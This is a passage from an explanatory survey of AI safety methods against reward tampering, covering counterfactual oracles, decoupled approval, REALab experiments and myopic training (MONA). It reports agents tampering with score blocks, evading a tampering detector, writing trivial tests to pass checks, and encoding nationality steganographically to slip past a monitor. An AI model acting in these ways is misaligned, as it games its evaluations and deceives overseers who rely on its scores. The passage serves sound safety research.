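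Christiano names three conditions for the game to work. "Explicability" means that A can explain its choices nearly as well as it can make them. A drone's controller would fail this condition if it flew very well but couldn't explain its motor commands, as might happen. "Efficacy" means that the operator, with help from other agents, can judge proposals as if she were as clever as those agents. "Soundness" means that A can't learn to undermine the evaluation, for example with a proposal that corrupts the operator's judgement as soon as she reads it.

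In an earlier version, a slightly less intelligent program called a "watchdog" filtered everything before the operator saw it, which was meant to protect soundness. Christiano dropped this after realising that A and B might be able to communicate with the watchdog through the messages it was filtering. According to the essay, anyone could write the code for the overall design at the time, but it would perform poorly in most domains.

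### Forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle applies random selection to forecasts. It earns a reward only when its answer is randomly erased before anyone reads it, which removes the reward for self-fulfilling forecasts. For example, a forecast that a share price will rise could lead traders to buy and push the price up, but the oracle is rewarded only when traders haven't seen the forecast.

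Suppose a company's shares will trade at either 90 or 110 in three months, with equal probability, if nobody reads the forecast. Publishing a forecast of 100 changes nothing, but publishing a forecast of 20 starts a panic, and the price falls to exactly 20. The score is minus the square of the error, so a perfect score is 0.

| Forecast | Average score if the public reads it | Average score if nobody reads it |
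|---|---|---|
| 100 | −100 | −100 |
| 20 | 0 | −6,500 |

An oracle rewarded for its public forecasts does best by announcing 20 and causing the crash, because a crash makes the price perfectly predictable. For the counterfactual oracle, only the last column matters. If erasures happen 1% of the time, a forecast of 100 earns −1 on average and a forecast of 20 earns −65, so it forecasts 100. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) shows the same result as a diagram in which the actual state of the world no longer has a path to the oracle's reward.

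The oracle's answer describes a world in which nobody has read it, which is often what people want from a warning. If an oracle predicts an accident and its readers prevent it, an ordinary scoring rule would penalise the oracle even though its warning was useful. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) calls such predictions self-negating and proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the world model the oracle uses for planning. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, notes that the design doesn't need a reward function, since a system that predicts the next item in a sequence can have the same counterfactual property.

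Real erasures restrict the questions that people can ask. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that if people ask whether a medical treatment will work, somebody has to test the treatment even when an erasure has hidden the answer, since otherwise there is nothing to score the oracle against. People also must not put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first oracle could anticipate this and predict a world in which people have read the second one's answer.

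*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* connects this design to Christiano's loop. An erasure, like the coin coming up heads, selects a case for training after the system has committed to an output. If the oracle forecasts Hugh's rating of an action, its answer is the prediction that Arthur acts on. Hugh can look at the proposed action before he rates it, but he must not see the predicted rating, because it could influence him.

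Removing the reward for manipulation doesn't guarantee that an oracle will ignore the effects of its answers. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues that oracles are unlikely to ignore these effects by default, and that counterfactual oracles are safer only to the degree that training makes them do so.

Several oracles can also undo each other's protection. A commenter on the post about supervised learning notes that separate groups might each run a counterfactual oracle with its own random erasures. When one bank's share price forecast is erased, the public can still read another bank's. If the second bank forecasts 20 and the price crashes to 20, the first bank's oracle learns that 20 was the right answer.

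## Decoupled feedback, where one action is judged and another is taken

In Christiano's challenge game, the system discards every proposal that a human has scored. Decoupling is less wasteful because the agent keeps acting, and the overseer scores a second action that the agent chose separately. The idea came from a mathematical result about what an agent can learn when some of its rewards are false.

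### When false rewards make learning impossible

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. In the paper's model, every state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns it into the reward that the robot observes, which is always 1 in the shower. The robot has no access to the true rewards or the corruption function.

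If the designers can't rule out any possible corruption, the robot has no way to learn what it should do. The proof pairs every possible world with one where the true rewards are reversed. For example, showering might be worth 0 and baking cakes 1 in one world, with the values swapped in the other. The corruption function in each world can be chosen so that the robot observes the same rewards in both. The robot then can't tell the worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both, and its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step. Over 100 steps, a robot that earns 80 in one world earns 20 in the other.

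The theorem is about *regret*, the true reward an agent loses compared with an ideal agent that knows which world it is in. Without some limit on the corruption, any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

An agent can do badly even if it knows that some rewards are false. Everitt and colleagues also study an agent that treats observed rewards purely as evidence and tries to maximise the true ones. They construct a set of worlds, each with at most two corrupt states, in which this agent may settle in a corrupt state permanently. With 100 states that might be corrupt, it can lose 0.99 per step in the long run, out of a possible 1. This can happen because the robot learns about the shower's reward only while it is in the shower. Everitt and colleagues call such a corrupt state "self-aggrandising" because no observation from elsewhere can contradict its high reward.

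Their remedy is *decoupled reinforcement learning*, in which an agent can learn about the reward of one state while in another. The robot might ask somebody in the kitchen what showering is worth. Suppose at most q states corrupt the answers the robot receives in them. The robot can then learn the true reward of showering by asking from a state known to be safe, or by asking from more than 2q different states and taking a majority vote. With one corrupt room and three rooms to ask in, at least two of the answers are right.

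Ordinary reinforcement learning fails this condition whenever there is any corruption, because each state's reward can be observed only from that state. Everitt and colleagues think careful human evaluations could meet it, because a supervisor can discuss any situation once the robot is safely back in the laboratory. Stories about human life could also meet it, since a story told in almost any situation can describe almost any other.

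The vote works only if the corruption depends on where the robot asks, not on what it asks about. If everyone in the household is wrong about showers, the robot will get the same wrong answer in every room. Decoupled approval relies on a similar assumption.

### Two draws from one policy

Feedback about a random state may have little to do with what an agent is doing. In decoupled approval, Uesato and colleagues therefore ask for feedback about the agent's current state and vary only the action. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues described the method as closely related to counterfactual oracles when they announced the work, and said they designed it to fit easily into standard deep reinforcement learning.

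The setting is the formal model behind REALab, called a *corrupt-feedback Markov decision process*. One step of the policy-gradient version goes as follows.

1. The agent observes the state s.
2. It draws an executed action a and a query action k from the same policy, independently of each other.
3. It carries out a, and the world moves to a new state s′. This state depends on a but not on k.
4. The overseer's true approval of the query is δ(s, k), but the agent receives c(s′, k, δ(s, k)), which the new state may have corrupted.
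5. Training changes the probability of the query action:

θ ← θ + α · c(s′, k, δ(s, k)) · ∇ log π(k | s)

If k always equaled a, this would be an ordinary policy gradient with approval as the reward. Here, the executed action gets no credit or blame and only determines the agent's next state and what happens to the feedback.

The overseer can answer after the agent has acted. Training uses no later scores, so the theory assumes that the overseer knows the environment well enough to judge the long-run consequences of the queried action.

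If the purchasing assistant places a sound order 95% of the time and alters the survey 5% of the time, the two draws match in 90.5% of steps. The assistant can therefore be altering the survey while the manager scores a query about altering it. But because the draws are independent, the assistant is just as likely to be altering the survey when the query is about a sound order, and the score for that query is inflated equally.

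The proof makes this precise. Suppose that corruption adds an amount b(s′), which depends on the state that the agent reaches but is the same for every query. The average update is then proportional to

E[(δ(s, k) + b(s′)) · ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) · ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[b(s′)] · E[∇ log π(k | s)]

The last term splits into a product because s′ and k are independent. Since ∇ log π equals ∇π divided by π, and averaging over queries multiplies each term by π, the second factor is the sum of ∇π over all actions. That sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. The whole term is therefore zero, so the corruption doesn't change the average update.

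In ordinary training, b(s′) depends on the action that the update reinforces, so the expectation doesn't factor, and an action that leads to a large b(s′) becomes more likely.

Decoupled feedback doesn't require the overseer to recognise tampering, but it still depends on the overseer's judgement. If the manager mistakes an alteration of the survey for useful housekeeping and rates it above a sound order, decoupled training will teach the assistant to alter the survey.

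The proof also covers only the average update. It does not show that a neural network trained this way will learn the best policy or behave well in situations unlike those in training.

### The purchasing assistant at equal odds

To illustrate the calculation, suppose the purchasing assistant currently alters the survey half the time and places a sound order the other half. As before, true approval is 0 for the alteration and 1 for the order, and an alteration adds 10 to the score, but somebody now restores the survey after each step.

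Suppose the policy has one adjustable number x, the tampering *logit*, and tampers with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Raising x makes tampering more likely. The gradient ∇ log π is 1 − p for the alteration and −p for the order, or +0.5 and −0.5 when p = 0.5.

Under ordinary training, the assistant receives a score for what it did. Half the time it alters the survey and scores 10, which raises x by 5 (before multiplying by the step size α). The other half, it places an order and scores 1, which lowers x by 0.5. The average change is 0.25 × (10 − 1) = +2.25, so the assistant learns to tamper.

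With decoupling, there are four equally likely cases.

| Executed action | Query action | Recorded score | Push on the tampering logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound order | Sound order | 1 | −0.5 |
| Sound order | Alter the survey | 0 | 0 |
| Alter the survey | Sound order | 11 | −5.5 |
| Alter the survey | Alter the survey | 10 | +5 |

Queries about the alteration now score 5 on average, and queries about the order score 6. The average push is 0.25 × (5 − 6) = −0.25, the same as honest scores of 0 and 1 would give. The assistant still tampers half the time at first but gradually learns to stop.

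Decoupled feedback makes the updates noisy. A single update can move x by 5 in the wrong direction, while the average change is only 0.25 in the right direction. If the policy stayed at equal odds, the accumulated average change would take about 220 updates to match the typical size of the random variation. A larger bonus from tampering would make the noise worse.

A lasting alteration would also cancel out. If nobody restored the survey, every later score would be 10 points too high whatever the query, and the order would keep its lead of 1 point. If the altered survey instead recorded a 10 for everything, steps with an alteration would carry no information. As long as somebody kept restoring the survey, the remaining steps would still favour the order, with an average push of 0.25 × (5 − 5.5) = −0.125. If nobody restored it, the assistant would have nothing left to learn from.

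### Tampering that favours itself

The cancellation fails if tampering raises scores for some queries more than others. The worst case is a *self-aggrandising action*, which raises the score specifically for queries about that action. For example, the assistant might persuade the manager that rewriting surveys is an excellent use of its time. The manager would then rate proposals to rewrite surveys highly and rate sound orders as before.

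Suppose that tampering adds 10 to queries about tampering and nothing to queries about orders. A query about tampering gets the bonus only if the executed action was also tampering, which happens with probability p. Its average score is therefore 10p, compared with 1 for the order, and the average push on the tampering logit is

p(1 − p) · (10p − 1)

This is positive whenever p is above 0.1. At p = 0.5, the push is 0.25 × (5 − 1) = +1, so decoupled training reinforces tampering, but less strongly than ordinary training does. At p = 0.05, the push is about −0.02, and tampering slowly disappears.

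The outcome thus depends on how often the assistant tampers at the start. If it rarely tampers, the two draws are rarely both tampering, so the bonus seldom goes to a query about tampering. Once it tampers more than a tenth of the time, each increase makes the next one more likely. The threshold is the difference in true approval divided by the size of the bonus, so a bonus of 1,000 would lower it to 0.1%. Random variation in the updates could also push the assistant past the threshold.

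Uesato and colleagues concede that their assumption is too strong for many real settings. They suspect that decoupling would still work with high probability if self-aggrandising actions were rare enough at every step, but leave the proof to future work. Manipulation of people seems more likely to break the assumption than tampering with stored numbers, because persuasion usually changes someone's opinion of something in particular, and a manipulative assistant would gain little by raising a manager's opinion of every proposal equally.

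### Why Q-learning needs a correction

In decoupled Q-learning, the agent still usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but it updates its estimate for the queried action instead of the executed one. This simple change can fail even when tampering raises all scores equally.

Uesato and colleagues demonstrate the failure in a tiny environment with the same numbers as the purchasing example (true approvals of 1 and 0, and a corruption of 10). The two draws are independent at any given moment, but both depend on a policy that changes during training. While tampering has the higher estimate, the agent both tampers and asks about tampering more often, so most of its questions about tampering come when scores are inflated. If the sound action gains the higher estimate, the agent mostly asks about that action when scores are uncorrupted, so its estimate falls again. Statisticians call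 this *confounding*, because the policy influences both the tampering and the questions and so creates a correlation between them.

The solution is an *importance-sampling correction*, which divides each update by the probability of the query. Rare queries then produce larger updates, so on average every estimate moves at the same rate however often the agent asks about it. Uesato and colleagues prove that, with this correction and a shared offset, the differences between the estimates converge to the differences in true approval, so the estimates rank the actions correctly even if they are all too high. The policy gradient needs no separate correction, because ∇ log π already divides by the query's probability.

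Each Q-learning method was run 100 times from random starting estimates. The estimates favoured the sound action on more than 80% of steps in 98 runs with the correction, 15 runs without it, and no runs when the agent asked about the action it had just taken.

### The REALab experiment

The main test used REALab, the simulated world where two movable blocks store the score. In the Unlock Door task, the agent opens the door to the large apple by standing on a sensor. Collecting that apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small apples first. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the stored score ever differed from the true one by more than 10.

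The overseer was a neural network already trained on the task. It scored each queried action by how far its estimated value exceeded the average for the available actions, with no added penalty for tampering. The approval-trained agents learned over roughly 100 million steps. The returns below use the true rewards.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
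| Approval with Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled Q-learning, no correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval with policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the blocks can't affect | 6% | 14.8 |

Compared with approval alone, decoupling reduced tampering by more than half in the Q-learning agent and by two thirds in the policy-gradient agent. The decoupled policy-gradient agent disturbed the blocks no more often than an agent with nothing to gain from doing so. Its return was only 0.3 higher than the plain approval agent's, which is within the variation between training runs, so the tampering rates are the better evidence.

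The team also tried a more obvious solution, a network trained to detect tampering. On a standard agent that it had not seen before, the detector caught every episode with tampering. They then used it to penalise a new agent during training and to end an episode whenever the estimated probability of tampering exceeded 50%. This agent could gain reward by evading the detector, and it learned to spin between the two blocks and nudge each one a little at a time. It tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% of episodes it did so without setting off the detector. Adding the same detector to the agent trained on protected rewards, which had no reason to evade it, reduced tampering from 6% to 2%.

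Two further experiments had mixed results. In 1,000 randomly generated worlds with ten states and four actions each, the decoupled policy gradient earned over 80% of the overseer's own return in every world, while the version without decoupling did so in 35% of them. Uesato and colleagues had deliberately made the corruption in these worlds larger than the rewards. In another apple-collecting task, they used an overseer that had learned to avoid tampering. All the approval-trained agents tampered in at most 3% of episodes, which left little tampering for decoupling to prevent.

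The REALab results warrant caution. Most of the figures average only two training runs per method. The overseer was also far more consistent and patient than a person could be, since nobody could answer 100 million queries. Most importantly, it had learned the task from true rewards that no agent could corrupt, and such secure feedback may not exist in practice. The experiment therefore shows that decoupling can protect good judgements on their way to the agent, but an office manager would have to form those judgements from experience, without such feedback.

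Kumar and colleagues add that REALab's blocks are less connected to the agent's task than people are in the real world, which makes tampering less likely in the simulation. However, Uesato and colleagues note that REALab does not strictly satisfy their assumption about shared offsets. The method still worked there, so it can tolerate some departure from that assumption.

Decoupling also does nothing to prevent accidental damage. Farquhar and colleagues, who interpret decoupled approval as a special case of their path-specific objectives, found an example in a simulated recommendation system. Removing the system's incentive to change its users' preferences slowed the drift in those preferences but didn't stop it. Users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their tastes somewhat.

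### Few tests on language models

No published work appears to test decoupled approval on language models. The experiments in *MONA* train language models on immediate approval, but the overseer scores the action the model takes.

In the closest test, *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on arithmetic, summarising news articles, and judging whether film reviews were positive. In one condition, the model graded its own answer and received that grade as its reward. In another, it still graded itself, but the reward came from an external measure of the answer's quality. In the control condition, it received the external reward without grading itself.

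When its own grades set the reward, Llama soon learned to give its summaries nearly full marks. Its reward rose to about 0.95, while its measured accuracy was about 0.05, compared with 0.20 in the control group. On this task, self-grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 on average when they set the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't. Africa and Ting attribute the 0.55 gap to the models' ordinary overconfidence. On the other two tasks, where right and wrong answers are clearer, the gap was close to zero or negative when grades didn't affect the reward. Mistral inflated its arithmetic grades when they set its reward but still got about 75% of the answers right.

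This supports the idea that a model will exploit a score it controls and has less reason to inflate one it doesn't control. But it doesn't test decoupled approval, because Africa and Ting replaced the corruptible score with a reliable one and never drew a separate query. They also warn that a model more aware of its situation might inflate its grades for other reasons, such as influencing whether its developer deploys it.

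A more direct test could use a setting like the one in *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), where a model that writes code can also overwrite the program that evaluates it. That paper studies a different remedy, which acts on the model's internal representations, and acknowledges that restricting the model's file permissions would generally be simpler. With decoupling, the model would write two programs for each problem, and the system would execute one and score the other. If the executed program made the evaluator pass everything, the scored program would pass whether it was good or bad, so the model would gain nothing by tampering.

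Scoring code usually means running it, so the query would be executed too and could tamper with its own score. An overseer could avoid this by judging the query from its text, but would miss faults that only a test would reveal. The system could also run the query without giving it access to the evaluator, but if that works, the same restriction could apply to every program the model writes, and decoupling would add little.

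## Short-sighted training with a far-sighted overseer

In *myopic*, or short-sighted, training, an agent learns from the score of the action it carries out, whereas a decoupled agent learns from the score of a different action. The myopic agent's action gets no credit for later scores, which removes the reward for altering the survey today to score well tomorrow. This also removes the reward for useful preparation, so the overseer has to include an action's later benefits in its immediate score.

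### What a discount of zero removes

Suppose altering the office survey affects only later scores, so the alteration gets its honest score of 0. If the purchasing assistant again makes six choices in a day and alters the survey first, each of the five sound orders that follow scores 11 instead of 1. The return at the start of the day depends on the discount factor.

| Discount factor | Six sound orders | One alteration, then five sound orders |
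|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 55 |
| 0.9 | 4.69 | 40.54 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.22 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The alteration still has the higher return at a discount factor of 0.1, because a bonus of 10 per order outweighs the heavy discounting. No bonus is large enough to give it the higher return when the factor is 0. In the policy-gradient formula, a discount factor of 0 replaces the return G with the reward for the current action, so later scores don't affect the update.

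The alteration in this example is part of a *multi-step reward hack*, *MONA*'s term for an undesired strategy that gets a high return only because at least two of its steps work together. Myopic training doesn't prevent a *single-step reward hack*, in which one undesired action, such as an alteration that immediately raises its own score, earns a high score by itself.

There are practical reasons to accept this limit. A single action gives an agent fewer ways to mislead its overseer than a long plan does, and early steps of a plan can spoil the evaluation of later ones. Designers can also choose how much the agent does in one step, and the paper advises keeping each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately, which might mean very small steps for a very capable agent.

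A discount factor of 0 also discourages useful plans. If the assistant asks three suppliers for quotes, the office gains nothing that day but saves money the next week. An agent trained only on immediate results would never learn to ask. The manager can fix this by giving the request a good score straight away, because it is likely to lead to a better order.

People who train machines by hand seem to do this naturally. TAMER, a framework that W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone developed in the late 2000s, lets a person watch an agent and reward or punish it by pressing keys. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that the original version sets the discount factor to 0. The agent learns to predict the trainer's feedback and picks the action with the highest predicted feedback. According to *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*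 (2021), TAMER relies on the trainer to consider each action's long-term effects. In that paper's experiments on a 10-by-10 grid, TAMER did poorly when the feedback contained only the immediate reward, but ordinary Q-learning did not.

TAMER was designed to let ordinary people teach agents. MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) uses the same combination of short-sighted training and a far-sighted overseer to address reward hacking.

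### MONA's objective

An ordinary agent at step i tries to maximise

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + γ · r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² · r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …

A MONA agent tries to maximise only

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The request for quotes might have an rᴵ of −0.1, because of the time it takes, and an rᴬ of 0.9. In practice the overseer can give one score that covers both.

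Training a neural network this way requires little beyond standard methods. The agent works through a whole task as usual. The training program then splits the record into single steps, adds the approval to each step's reward if it isn't already included, and runs an ordinary policy-gradient update as though each step were a complete task.

The approval can come from a person, a committee, a hand-written rule or another AI model. The overseer may take weeks to decide, and the agent may explain why its action is a good idea, although this gives the agent another chance to mislead the overseer. The only firm condition is that approval must not depend on the action's actual outcome.

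If rᴬ equals the average return that the best possible policy would go on to earn, the MONA agent learns a policy that is optimal over the whole task. If rᴬ instead equals the return that a human expert would go on to earn, the agent does at least as well as the expert. It may do better, which imitation could not, because at every step it picks the best action on the assumption that the expert takes over afterwards. Both results assume that the overseer can supply these values exactly, which is the main difficulty.

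### The theorem on incentives

*MONA* uses the same kind of diagram as the earlier work on path-specific objectives to describe what myopic training removes. In this diagram, action aᵢ leads to state sᵢ, which determines the two rewards for that step and leads to sᵢ₊₁, sᵢ₊₂ and so on. The agent has a *control incentive* on anything that lies on a chain of arrows from its action to a reward used to train that action.

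For ordinary reinforcement learning, such a chain runs through every later state to every later reward, so the agent has an incentive to control all of them. For a MONA agent, only two chains count:

aᵢ → sᵢ → rᴵᵢ and aᵢ → sᵢ → rᴬᵢ

The agent therefore has a control incentive on sᵢ and on its two immediate rewards, but on no later state or reward. The agent may be able to predict the later rewards accurately, but training gives this action no credit for them.

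The proof is short and relies mostly on the diagram, which has no arrow from later states back to rᴬᵢ. The missing arrow represents the condition that approval must not depend on results. If the overseer waits a week to see how an action turns out, the arrow is present and the agent again has an incentive to control what happens that week. Even without the arrow, the agent has an incentive to control the approval itself, for example by making a human rater believe that the action will turn out well.

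An agent with no incentive to carry out a multi-step hack might still do so by accident, if the first step also happens to earn a high score. The DeepMind team could not prove in general that this won't happen, or even that looking further ahead always raises the total reward. In a small counterexample, an agent that looks one step ahead gets a total reward of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead gets −91. The team thinks finding a reward hack by accident is much less dangerous than searching for one, because strategies that look good but aren't are hard to find by luck.

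Like MONA, decoupled approval ignores later scores, but MONA executes the action that the overseer judges. That action can therefore raise its own score if it can affect whatever carries the score, as it could with REALab's blocks. MONA doesn't need decoupled approval's assumption that tampering raises all scores equally, but it relies on other safeguards to protect the score on its way back to the agent.

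### Tests that are easy to pass

The DeepMind team tried MONA in three environments. Rohin Shah, the paper's senior author, stressed in the comments on the *MONA* blog post that ordinary training and MONA received identical feedback in the main experiments. The two methods differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

In the first environment, the programming task, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model writes ten tests and then a program that has to pass them. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the team told it that it was a "bad programmer" and should write an incorrect solution, which left room for improvement during training. The score for the tests counted for a tenth as much as the score for the program and did not measure how much of the problem the tests covered.

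Suppose ten thorough tests and ten easy tests are all correct, and the program would pass seven of the thorough ones but all of the easy ones.

| Tests | Score for the tests | Score for the program | Credit for the tests under ordinary training | Credit for the tests under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Easy | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training reinforces easy tests more than thorough ones, while MONA reinforces both equally. MONA thus removes a reason to write easy tests without adding a reason to write thorough ones. The score for the tests may slightly favour easy ones, because they are easier to write correctly.

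The models behaved as expected from these numbers. After 300 to 400 training steps, both agents wrote reasonable programs, but their tests already differed. One problem was to write a function that capitalises the first and last letter of every word. The ordinary agent tested it only on single words and an empty string, while the MONA agent's tests included whole sentences and single letters.

By about step 500, the ordinary agent was cheating openly. When asked to sort a list of numbers, it wrote a program that returned its input unchanged and ten identical tests that used an already sorted list. The MONA agent sorted the list. Later in training, the ordinary agent's programs returned a constant. A penalty for long programs probably encouraged this cheating, since returning the input takes less code than sorting it.

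Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary agents scored higher on their own tests and the MONA agents scored higher on a separate set of good tests. The MONA agents tried the cheating strategy during training, but nothing reinforced it. Some of their programs also hardcoded the expected answers, a single-step hack, but the length penalty kept this from increasing their reward.

### Nationality in the loan summaries

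In the second environment, the model decides on applications for a $5,000 loan. It summarises each application, then accepts or rejects it after reading only the summary. The team wanted decisions that ignored the applicant's nationality, so a second language model rated each summary from 0 to 10 for references to nationality, and this rating lowered the score by up to 1.

The team built artificial applications to make cheating worthwhile. It labelled an applicant acceptable if income exceeded expenses, then reversed 30% of these labels at random. It then made every applicant labelled acceptable Welsh and every other applicant English. Cash flow therefore matched the label 70% of the time, and nationality always matched it. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

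The ordinary agents earned nearly perfect scores, well above the MONA agents' score of about 0.4, and the monitor rarely objected. To find out how they did it, the team changed only the nationality on each application. The ordinary agents' scores collapsed, so their decisions depended on nationality even though their summaries never mentioned it. The change did not affect the MONA agents' scores.

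The ordinary agents had hidden nationality in the tone of the summary, a form of *steganography*, which means hiding information in innocent-looking text. One applicant earned $61,468 and spent $61,113. When the application said she was Welsh, the summary described a very low debt-to-income ratio. When it said she was English, the summary described the same figures as leaving "very little disposable income". Neither step was useful without the other, because a slanted summary earns no reward until somebody uses it to make a decision.

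A reader other than the agent can also use the slant in the summaries. The team gave them to a copy of Gemini with no further training. Early on, this copy used the slant nearly as well as the agent did, which means the agent had learned to write summaries that push any reader towards the right answer. Later, the agent did much better with its own summaries than the copy did, so it had developed something closer to a private code between its two steps. In a related experiment, the hidden nationality reappeared even under myopic training when approval was based on letting a frozen model finish the task.

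In one run, the team accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so the agent earned more for mentioning nationality. The results were almost the same: the agent still left nationality out of its summaries and encoded it in their tone. This casts doubt on the idea that the monitor taught the ordinary agents to hide nationality.

The model probably already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training began. The researchers suspect that earlier safety training made it avoid open bias. Training can only reinforce behavior that a model produces, and this model hardly ever showed bias openly, so it learned to show it in a hidden way. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about evading monitors than it first appears. It is still good evidence about long-run credit, because the slant appeared only when the summary got credit for the decision.

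### The blocked camera

Both language model environments have only two steps. To study longer plans, the team used the grid world in which an agent can block a camera with one box and then collect the reward twice. The grid is 4 by 4, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. The designers want it to push only one box into the hole and then stop.

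To set the approval, the team first computed a policy that does this, then scored each action by how well that policy could continue from there. Under this approval, a fully myopic agent pushed in one box, while agents with long enough horizons blocked the camera. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, found the same contrast in the released data, where reward hacking occurred in 91.5% of cases under ordinary training and in none under MONA.

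One variation helps explain why MONA works by testing whether it only keeps an agent from discovering the hack, which would make it little use for a model that already knows one. The team started training from a policy that always blocked the camera. MONA trained the habit away in about as many steps as it took to learn the task from scratch.

This environment favors MONA because the overseer's approval came from a complete solution to the task, which overseers of useful agents will rarely have.

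Another environment gave no clear result. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the team expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried signals, such as opening at 0.0001 when they valued an item highly and at 0.01 when they didn't. But they always went back to competitive bidding, as the MONA agents did, so there was no hack for MONA to prevent.

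### An equivalent reward for every approval score

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, had argued against myopic training in 2020, and Shah had defended it. Part of their disagreement is mathematical.

Let M(s, a) be the overseer's approval of action a in state s. Ngo points out that anyone can turn it into an ordinary reward:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ · max M(s′, a′)

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state s′. An agent that maximises its long-run return under R prefers the same actions as an agent that maximises M one step at a time.

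Suppose the manager's approval is 0.8 for asking for quotes and 0.5 for ordering at once, and the best action after the quotes arrive has an approval of 0.9. With γ at 0.9, the reward for asking under R is 0.8 − 0.9 × 0.9 = −0.01. The best continuation is worth 0.9, or 0.81 after discounting, so the return for asking is −0.01 + 0.81 = 0.8, the manager's original approval. The same cancellation happens at every later step, so each action's return equals its approval.

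Myopic training doesn't in itself make an agent's best behaviour any safer, because if some approval scores lead to good behaviour, a long-sighted agent with the matching reward would behave the same way. And if the approval scores come from someone who cares about the distant future, an agent may have to think that far ahead to predict them. Ngo concludes that an agent trained myopically may still think long-term.

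Shah agrees with all of this but sees no reason to make the conversion, because the overseer has already worked out which actions deserve credit, and an agent trained on R would have to work it out again. His main argument is that a small error in a reward can make a disastrous outcome the best one available, whereas a small error in approval usually just makes one action look a little better than it should. In one boat-racing game, an agent earned points for hitting targets along the course and learned to drive in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly. A person judging each action would not have approved of the circling. Shah admits that a person giving rewards might also have prevented it, but he thinks people are better at giving approval than rewards.

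The equivalence also assumes that the agent can't influence the scoring. If it can, Ngo concedes, the two kinds of training may have very different results, because a long-sighted agent, unlike a myopic one, has a reason to steer towards situations where scores are inflated. He gave this little weight because he thought an agent would hardly ever discover a way to tamper by accident during training, so any agent that did tamper must already have wanted to.

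That looked more reasonable in 2020 than it does now. Language models begin reinforcement learning with a good knowledge of how test files work, and Quan and colleagues collected cases that include a model replacing the function that checked its answers. Such a model can try tampering without first discovering it by chance or having a lasting goal of doing it. Once it tries, ordinary training will reinforce the attempt.

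### Berries and emails

Ngo's other objection is that approval good enough to train a capable agent would reward the same dangerous behaviour as an ordinary reward. For example, an agent that earns points for collecting berries has a reason to gain land, money and influence, since all of these help it collect more berries. An overseer who approves of actions he expects to lead to more berries will also approve of gaining them, if he predicts well.

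Shah replies that an overseer who saw the agent trying to take over the world for the sake of berries would disapprove, and the agent would stop. Ngo answers that someone who gives rewards could punish the attempt just as well, if they noticed it. Another participant suggests that a dangerous plan is less likely because it would need approval at many separate steps. Ngo doesn't think the steps are really separate, because the overseer asks the same question about berries each time.

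They also disagree about how much harder myopic training makes the overseer's job. When an agent sends an email, a myopic overseer has to decide immediately whether it was good. With ordinary training, the overseer can give the email 0, wait for the reply, and reward or punish the agent then. Training passes the credit back to the email automatically. Ngo makes the same point about the Go program AlphaGo, whose designers needed only a rule for who had won. Ngo thinks the program would have taken years or decades longer if they had needed to understand the merits of each move beforehand.

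Shah's first answer was that the overseer could let the whole exchange finish and then score each email separately. Ngo calls this "semi-myopia" and agrees that it makes the job easier. But it gives up most of the protection, because if a series of emails gradually misleads the overseer about how well things are going, he will look back and approve of every one, just as ordinary training would have reinforced them. Shah agreed that an overseer who fears manipulation over a certain number of actions should judge sooner than that.

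An overseer who judges each action without waiting for its consequences still has to predict them. Ngo describes an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with pro-AI propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer predicts the rest of the book. If his prediction is detailed enough, the propaganda influences him before the agent has written it. If it isn't, Ngo doubts that the overseer could supervise complicated tasks, such as building a rocket, which depends on using the right nuts and bolts. Ngo makes an exception for agents that score well by copying what the overseer would do, since nobody then judges the consequences of what they write, but he doubts that they could compete with other methods.

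By the end, Shah and Ngo had narrowed their disagreement to whether people can judge an action without estimating its consequences. Shah thinks people mostly rely on habits and rules of thumb, and often reject an action without calculating anything. Ngo thinks they naturally judge by outcomes, although he accepts that approval suits tasks where everyone already knows roughly what the agent should do. Shah also assumes an overseer more capable than the agent, perhaps with help from other AI systems. If the agent is more capable, he would not expect myopic training to be much better than ordinary training.

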